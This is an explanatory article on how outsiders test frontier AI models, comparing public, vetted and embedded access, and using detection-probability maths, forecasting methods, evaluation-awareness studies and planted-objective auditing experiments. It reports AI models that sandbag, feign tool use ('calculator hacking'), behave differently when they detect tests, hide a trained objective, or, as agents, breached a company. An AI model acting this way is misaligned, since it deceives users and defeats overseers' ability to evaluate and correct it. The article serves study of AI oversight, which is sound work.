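# Public Testing of Frontier AI Models: Open Access, Vetted Access and Staged Release

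## Who tests frontier models and what they can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, typically a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The few companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a pathogen, and for unintended behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Outsiders test them too. The usual reason, given in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), is that internal testing is critical, but pace, scale and commercial pressure can leave even a well-meaning developer with blind spots.

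How much outsiders can test depends first on what access the developer gives them. The developer can open a new model to everyone, offer it to paying partners, give access to a few specialist evaluators, or allow no outside access. A single model may go through several of these arrangements in turn.

Debate about access to frontier models tends to conflate three things that vary separately: who gets access, how deeply they can examine the model, and when. A company that publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) lets anyone examine it in depth, but only from the day of release. A company that invites six evaluators into its offices may show them unfinished models, but only those six people see them. A chat website gives everyone shallow access to a finished model. People use the word "access" for all of these, so two people who disagree about "open access" may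 have different proposals in mind.

### The routes in

Public access is the broadest route, allowing anyone to query the model under ordinary terms of service, free or paid. Most people use a chat page, while programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send inputs to the model and collect its outputs. Testers can use an API to automate their work and put thousands of questions to a model overnight.

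Even general access, the broadest kind, lasts only as long as the developer and its government allow it. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, reports that three days later the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended it for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying.

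*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most independent assessment relies on publicly accessible products and public information. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed a "research API" for academic researchers who need more than this. Sufficiently trusted researchers could use it to find out which version of a model they were using, how large it was and what data went into it. The API would also keep old versions available so that a study could continue after the next release, and it would let researchers retrain the model on their own examples.

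Verified-user programmes check who users are and what they want the model for. A current example is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers GPT-5.5 to cybersecurity researchers and firms. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received or how far it allows them to probe the model.

In a partner-only release, the developer or a government chooses which organisations get access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way under Project Glasswing, whose members use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems rather than to test the model itself. A bank doing this may well learn about the model's failings, but nobody has asked it to look for them or to publish what it sees.

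External evaluators test frontier models for specific risks. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks by itself, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend), Irregular tests cyber abilities, and SecureBio works on biological risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside assessments it arranged for GPT-5, which covered long autonomous tasks, deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work.

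Governments run their own institutes to test frontier models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers.

The newest arrangement is the embedded assessor, an external evaluator who works at the developer with some of its staff's access. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces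 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complained that the arrangement was narrower than the "employee-like access" OpenAI had promised.

### How deeply a tester can look

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. A tester can use it to measure how often a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, whether that rate changes when the question is in Welsh, and whether the error is still there a month later. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that this access was enough for many evaluations in 2023 because those evaluations measured behaviour. But black-box access gives little insight into why a model behaves as it does, and it doesn't reveal failures that no tester happens to trigger.

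To see what slightly deeper access adds, it helps to know how a language model writes. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities; as $T$ approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring token. A black-box tester sees only the token drawn, but a tester who can also read the logits can tell, for example, that a worrying token had a one-in-a-thousand chance at that point. The black-box tester would need about a thousand draws, on average, to see that token once.

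Grey-box access is black-box access plus either a limited view of the model's internals, such as its logits, or the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Testers use fine-tuning to find out what someone with bad intentions could turn the model into. They need infrastructure and expertise as well as permission to do this. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight gpt-oss models, it ran fine-tuning experiments to estimate the worst that an attacker might achieve, and it asked outside assessors to review the method instead of repeating the runs. It explained that few organisations other than the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to the assessors' comments.

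White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes between an input and its output. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would raise or lower a chosen measure of performance. With this access, a tester can form a hypothesis about what causes a behaviour and check it by finding the internal values that accompany the behaviour, altering them and running the model again. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, often requires both inspecting and modifying those workings. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for safety evaluation, but they disagreed about how attainable they were.

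Embedded assessors do not quite fit at the far end of this scale. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see the model's architecture, according to CNA, so in that respect they have less access than a white-box tester would. But they also see things outside the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the engineers responsible. Someone with a complete copy of the weights still cannot tell whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere its own staff run the model.

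### The same model with and without safeguards

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit users' access to a model's abilities. Hurel and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is that network together with an interface, filters and a setting in which people use it. Several systems with quite different risks can share one model.

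Suppose a tester asks a public chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, and it refuses. The underlying model may lack useful information, it may have the information but have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked an answer the model had begun to generate. The refusal looks much the same in each case, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether the model lacks the dangerous capability or safeguards are blocking it.

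For this reason, OpenAI gives some evaluators a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Organisations that examined GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks tested it with and without safety measures. In a related exercise for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, subject experts used a helpful-only model to work through biological scenarios they had devised, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

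Testing the helpful-only version of a model measures what harmful help it could give if the safeguards failed. An alarming score does not mean that an ordinary customer could get the same help from the public product. Tests of the public product measure how well the safeguards hold, so a reassuring score is little evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights. Members of the public can normally test only the public product.

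In a middle case, the safeguards stay on but testers see more than the model's answers. OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This can expose sandbagging that may not show in the answer alone. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse than it could because it has detected a test.

### Before, at and after release

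Public testing begins at release, but evaluators can start earlier, on a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved partway through its development. In a survey answer in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Testing a checkpoint gives the developer more time to act on findings. However, the model may change afterwards, so a problem found in the checkpoint may be gone by launch, and new ones may have appeared.

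Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of the final checkpoint. Until recently, according to the paper, outside testers often got access to a model shortly before the public did. But a company uses its own models internally long before it sells them, and an incident can happen during that time. In Apollo's example, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the summer of 2026, at a much earlier stage of development than any final-checkpoint test. Apollo has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing holds regardless, and applies equally to public testing.

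Testing is also useful after release because developers change models, filters and surrounding software while people are using them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. According to RUSI, developers describe many of their own evaluations as harmless stand-ins for the real task, with results that are sensitive to noise and to the tools around the model. A benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of what users will get from the model a few months later.

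### Structured access

Developers have many options between publishing a model outright and locking it away, and much of the thinking about these options goes back to an idea called structured access. The researcher Toby Shevlane defined it in 2022, three years after OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In his definition, which Bucknall and Trager quote, the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to construct "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

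An API is the standard way to give people controlled access to a model. The model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests, so the developer can observe the requests, refuse some, and close accounts. If the developer also vets users, it can give different people different permissions for the same model.

Shevlane's second aim is hard to reconcile with outside testing. Fine-tuning and white-box access let researchers alter a model or see enough of it to copy it, which is also what a malicious user would want. Bucknall and Trager try to resolve this by identifying the minimum access each kind of research needs and proposing that developers grant it to people they have reason to trust. Their interviews suggest that under the ordinary restrictions, researchers chose their topics partly by what they could access, and dropped some projects on behaviour that appears only in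 the most capable models. The interviews date from the time of GPT-4. Embedded assessment has since given a few organisations more access, but it does little for university groups without a contract.

### The case for public testing and the case for vetted channels

The argument for letting the public test frontier models directly starts with the number and variety of people who would take part. A specialist team looks for dangers it knows about. Members of the public have a wider range of languages, trades, illnesses and grudges than any team could, and they use the model for purposes that no test plan covers.

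Then there is independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts regard as a problem, as CNA reports, and OpenAI requires assessors to submit their publications for approval. An ordinary customer has no such relationship to protect. Public access also makes claims checkable. If a company states that its model refuses a certain kind of request, any customer can try it, whereas a reader of a private evaluation of an unreleased model has to take the evaluator's word. (Checking works only while the version stays the same, which is why Bucknall and Trager put so much weight on stable versions.)

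Much of this case comes from people who do not call for open testing of everything. Brundage and colleagues consider the study of public products valuable but insufficient. RUSI's commentary criticizes gatekeeping but acknowledges reasonable arguments for graded release.

The proponents of vetted access are easier to identify, and they include the developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. It gives a safety reason, that some of the information would help malicious actors, and a separate commercial reason, that some is commercially sensitive. It prefers to give a few evaluators deep access and have them report their evidence and conclusions.

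Misuse is the most familiar worry. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of a cyber operation against about thirty targets. The worry is greater because some effects of a release cannot be reversed, especially when the weights are published. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could retrain its open models to remove the refusals, and that after release it could neither add protections nor revoke access. A developer can still do both with a model on its own servers, which limits how long abuse continues but does not undo an intrusion or recall information that a user has already saved.

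Independent researchers and evaluators defend vetting on other grounds, mainly that it allows deeper assessment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result, and that only secure access to non-public material can settle these questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that working inside the company allows deeper assessment under stronger security controls. Hurel and colleagues show why the number of people with access matters. They list seven security risks that arise even with third-party evaluators, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work ends, and relate the severity of each to the kind of access. Neither group is disinterested, since Google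 supported Hurel's project and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that carry out assessments, but their reasoning on this point is fairly ordinary security practice.

The two camps may disagree most sharply over who decides on access. RUSI's commentary asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. It contrasts the European Union with the United States. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models and evaluate them under published powers, in Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act. A US executive order of June 2026 envisages developers voluntarily letting the government preview models above a classified capability threshold before any other trusted partner.

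## Why more testers or deeper access should find more failures

Part of the case for public testing is that more people holding more conversations should come across more failures. Basic probability makes this claim precise and shows how a small team with deeper access could match a very large crowd.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a model fails in some particular way in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and that the conversations are independent of one another. One conversation passes without the failure with probability $1-p$, and $n$ conversations all pass without it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

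$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For small $p$ this is close to $1-e^{-np}$. The product $np$ is the expected number of failures, which is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing one. If a model fails once in a million queries and receives a million, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%. (A footnote in Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, equates the two, which works only when $np$ is well below one.)

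To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate $p$, a tester needs $n$ conversations, where $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $n = \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$, or roughly $3/p$. Conversely, after $n$ conversations without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. Ten thousand conversations without a failure are therefore consistent with a rate of almost 3 in 10,000. On a service that answers a billion queries a day, that rate would mean nearly 300,000 failures daily.

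Suppose, for illustration, that a failure occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000. Evaluators who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need 300,000 for a 95% chance. A million public conversations would contain ten cases on average, and almost certainly at least one. But a case is useful only if someone recognises it and reports it in a form others can act on. If that happens for 1 case in 1,000, useful reports come from only 1 conversation in 100 million, and a million conversations have about a 1% chance of producing one. If deeper access made the failure 100 times more likely to appear, the evaluators' 10,000 conversations would contain ten cases on average, as many as the million public conversations.

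| Arrangement | Conversations | Useful sightings per conversation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, ordinary access | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Public, every sighting reported | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| Public, 1 sighting in 1,000 reported | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1% |
| Evaluators, failure 100 times likelier to show | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

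The evaluators' rows are calculated as if evaluators recognise and report everything they see. On that basis, the public does as well as evaluators with ordinary access once it reports 1% of its sightings. It would have to report all of its sightings to do as well as evaluators with deeper access.

The reporting rate depends heavily on the kind of failure. Users noticed quickly when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter them. They were much less likely to notice "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the model using its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. At the rate measured for GPT-5.4, a million conversations would contain about 350 cases. But users who get the right sum have little reason to complain, and they cannot see the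 model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders had when they judged such behaviour. Organisers of contests and bug bounties pay for reports to raise the reporting rate, but payment does little to increase reports of a failure that leaves no trace in the answer.

### How deeper access makes failures easier to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access reduces false negatives, or tests that miss a real problem. They point out that black-box testers cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs by sampling alone, so their results depend on which techniques they try. Rate limits on the public product can also keep their samples too small for a statistically sound result.

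Short testing periods also limit the sample. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Their paper classifies kinds of access and reviews earlier research, so it gives reasons to expect an improvement but doesn't measure one.

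Angell and colleagues asked five small, openly available models 313 harmful questions. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 answers per question, the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for the Llama model and 63.9% for the Qwen model. A tester who took only one answer per question would have rated the two models equally safe.

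Ten thousand answers to every question is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They used access to the models' internals to make a second version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from that version and then corrected for the distortion. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability under the altered version, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from $k$ samples is

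$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The ratio gives less weight to harmful answers that the altered version produces more often than the original. Without this correction, the tester would measure only how dangerous the altered version was. Using the ratio, the researchers matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, ordinary sampling would produce a harmful answer in only about one in twenty batches of 500.

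By this measure, the hundredfold gain in the worked example is high. The result also comes from models far smaller than frontier ones and doesn't cover other uses of deep access, for which experiments that compare levels of access directly are a better guide. The method does show why the kind of access matters as well as the number of samples, because testers have to alter the model and read its probabilities, and they can't do either through a chat page.

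### Forecasting from a small test

Before release, nobody knows $p$ for a failure too rare to have appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate the risk of such failures. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a model can pass a test it would sometimes fail. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a query once in a hundred attempts, it will usually pass an ordinary test that uses the query once. They instead measure the query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to that exact query shows the behaviour being tested. They do this for a few hundred or a thousand queries and convert each probability $p_i$ to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises with the probability and makes the upper tail easier to extrapolate.

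They then take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that in the upper tail the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points and extend the line to the place where $S(\psi)=1/n$, with $n$ the number of queries expected after release. Converting that score back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst query among the $n$. To forecast the chance of at least one failure anywhere, they use the detection formula in a form that lets each query have its own probability:

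$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Even when every $p_i$ is low, this chance can be high if $n$ is large enough.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated large sets of queries asking for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler statistical model had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method, and underestimates matter most because they give a developer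 false reassurance.

The method also worked on a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecasting model. They warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open situations.

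These accuracy figures come from favourable conditions. The small and large sets contained the same kind of query, the large set was at most a thousand times the size of the small one, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives a similar warning about fitting a curve to the severity of a model's worst outputs. It proposes checks on fit and stability, specified in advance, for researchers to apply before they trust such a curve.

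Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoid some of the extrapolation by using records of past conversations. They take real conversations with an older model, stop each one after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count misbehaviour in those replies. Using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, they predicted whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and that they could also test with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, they got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% using those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

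Their worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, which they predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2. A tester relying on the forecast would have planned about 176,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, although about 8,500 would have been enough. The researchers also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10% under the detection formula.

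Outsiders can do a less accurate version of this with public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Records of past public use can therefore help test a new model before anyone outside has access to it, but the developer has the best records.

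Many testers search for inputs that cause failures. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this kind of search finds extreme failures but cannot measure how probable they are in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find a failure too rare ever to matter, or miss a common one because testers tried the wrong inputs. A successful attack found by an expert is therefore good evidence that a failure exists, but not of how often it occurs.

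### Testers who think alike and failures in one language

The detection formula still holds if some conversations are riskier than others, as long as each one is drawn independently from the whole range of use and $p$ is the average rate. Evaluators rarely sample this way. Suppose they build their 10,000 conversations from 100 scenarios with 100 variants each, and the variants of each scenario either all trigger the failure or none do. They have then made only 100 independent attempts, and the chance of finding a failure that affects 1 scenario in 100,000 is 0.1% instead of 10%.

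A public made up largely of people asking for help with emails also makes fewer independent attempts than its size suggests. But it brings more varied wording, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasing could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

If a failure occurs only in Welsh, in 1 of every 1,000 Welsh conversations, and 1% of the model's conversations are in Welsh, the overall rate is again 1 in 100,000. Evaluators who work only in English will never see it, however many conversations they hold. A million public conversations would include about 10,000 in Welsh and about ten failures. But evaluators who suspected a problem with Welsh would have a 95% chance of finding it within about 3,000 Welsh conversations. Public access therefore has its largest advantage over a small team when nobody knows where to look.

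The same applies to a failure that arises in only one trade, but the trade also affects who can recognise it. A patient who asks about a drug may receive a wrong dose and believe it, while a pharmacist who asks the same question is more likely to catch the error and be able to explain it. A count of conversations does not reflect this difference. A vetted programme that recruited widely across trades and languages could capture much of this benefit with far fewer people, though its organisers would still have to guess which trades and languages to include.

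### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model fails as often in a test as in ordinary use. Models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model detects every test and never misbehaves in one, no number of test conversations will reveal the failure.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Standard tests may be even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked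 GPT-5.2 directly, it classified 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from several well-known tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were among the clues.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness of being tested had little causal effect on the behaviour of several open-weight models. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test.

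There are signs that newer models cheat less when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. When a line was added saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

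According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Anthropic also accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

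Tests can make models look worse than they are in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models on a test of respecting warnings and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What the models thought the test was about seemed to matter more than whether they had recognized it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result is a reason to doubt alarming test scores as well as reassuring ones.

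Public access helps with the problem of test-awareness, regardless of how many people take part, because people with real work to do use the model for real tasks. This advantage shrinks when members of the public set out to test the model. Williams and colleagues noticed that the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came largely from users informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Deeper access can also help. Li and colleagues cite research in which testers detected test-awareness in a model's activations, and other work in which altering the relevant activations changed safety-relevant behaviour. A tester who can do both can compare how the same model acts with and without test-awareness.

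### What wider access costs

A rough estimate of the harm from misuse multiplies four quantities:

$$H = M \times \Delta s \times D \times T$$

Here $M$ is the number of users who try to cause harm each month, $\Delta s$ is the amount by which the model raises each one's chance of success, $D$ is the damage from one success, and $T$ is the number of months until the developer fixes the problem. Because $\Delta s$ is only the added chance, giving these users access to the model adds little expected damage if they could get the same help from a textbook or a rival's model.

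Wider access increases $M$, but it may also reduce $T$, because more people can find and report the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer can patch the flaw that makes a harm possible. Under vetted access, 10 ill-intentioned users a month get through, the model adds 1% to each one's chance of success, each success does $10,000 of damage, and the flaw goes unfixed for a year. The expected harm is $12,000. Under public access there are 1,000 such users a month, but someone reports the flaw and the developer fixes it in three days. The expected harm is $10,000, slightly less than under vetting despite a hundred times as many ill-intentioned users, and honest users get a corrected model almost a year earlier. If the fix took a month, the expected harm under public access would be $100,000, far more than under vetting. For patchable harms, public access leads to less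 expected harm when it shortens the time to a fix by a larger factor than it increases the number of people misusing the model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar patchable problem, although it involved the model's own unwanted actions rather than malicious users. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The episode is evidence that developers can learn from real use, but it doesn't show that the users had to be members of the public.

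When no fix is possible, finding a flaw early does not reduce $T$, so $T$ is the same under either arrangement. If the flaw in the example stayed open for a year in both cases, public access would cost $1.2 million and vetted access $12,000, because public access has a hundred times as many ill-intentioned users. Publishing a model's weights comes close to this case, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

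Other harms are irreversible because a single success does damage that nobody can repair, even if the developer then closes the route. The detection formula then applies to attackers. If they make $MT$ attempts over $T$ months, the chance that the model enables at least one additional success is $1-(1-\Delta s)^{MT}$. A larger crowd makes rare events of every kind more likely, including a successful attempt to cause a disaster.

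Giving more people access can bring the first useful report sooner without making it more likely to arrive before the first successful attack. If useful reports arrive at an average rate of $a$ a month and additional successful attacks at a rate of $b$, and both arrive at random, the chance that an attack comes first is $b/(a+b)$. Ten times as many users with the same mix of intentions would multiply both rates by ten and leave that chance unchanged. Vetting can lower it by excluding likely attackers while keeping people who recognise and report failures. When each attack does little damage, a developer can accept that one will sometimes come first in exchange for an earlier fix. When a single attack could kill large numbers of people, lowering the chance that an attack comes first matters more than finding the flaw a few weeks sooner.

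## Experiments comparing levels of access

Researchers can directly measure what deeper access adds by planting a flaw in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access and seeing who finds it. Because the researchers know the flaw is there, they can count misses as well as finds. Nobody can count misses for a commercial model, because its flaws are not all known.

Most of these experiments bear on a claim in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued there that a black-box auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but cannot show that one is absent, because no finite set of queries covers all possible inputs. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that cause harm, fine-tune the model to bring back abilities its developer tried to suppress, and examine its internal representations.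 For example, to test whether a model panders to users' politics, a black-box auditor can only compare its answers to professed conservatives and liberals, while a white-box auditor can also check whether the two groups are distinguishable in the model's activations. If they are not, that is better evidence that the model treats them alike than similar answers would be.

Casper and colleagues also described "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results. They surveyed earlier research and ran no experiments. Much of their evidence on attacks came from image classifiers, and they acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. Three of them worked at Apollo Research.

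Other papers view black-box testing more favorably. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum any audit needs and notes that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

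The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in 2025. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the automated graders that rate a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on fictional documents they had written about 52 supposed biases of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases, leaving the rest out of this second round.

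The model later exploited biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Marks and colleagues also trained it to conceal the aim. According to a summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), direct questioning never uncovered the aim under realistic conditions.

Four teams, who knew nothing about the model's training, then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

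The successful teams used conversations with the model, its training data and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. These kinds of evidence work well together. An auditor who notices that the model oddly favours chocolate can search the training data for chocolate and find documents about graders that reward it. The auditor could also find these documents through a feature that responds to text about graders' biases.

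The result fits Casper and colleagues' claim, but one team without deep access is very little evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that it was the API-only team, so the result cannot rule out luck at the usual 5% standard. With equal groups, meeting that standard would take at least three teams on each side, with every deep-access team succeeding and every other team failing, since there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. A single failure is also compatible with a success rate as high as 95% for API-only teams.

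Another limitation is that the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show whether examining the model's internals or reading the training documents made the difference. The documents were also unusually helpful because they described the biases the model was exploiting. If a commercial model developed an objective by accident, its training data might contain no such explanation.

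### Reading internals compared with asking questions

Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which allowed each audit to be run many times. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

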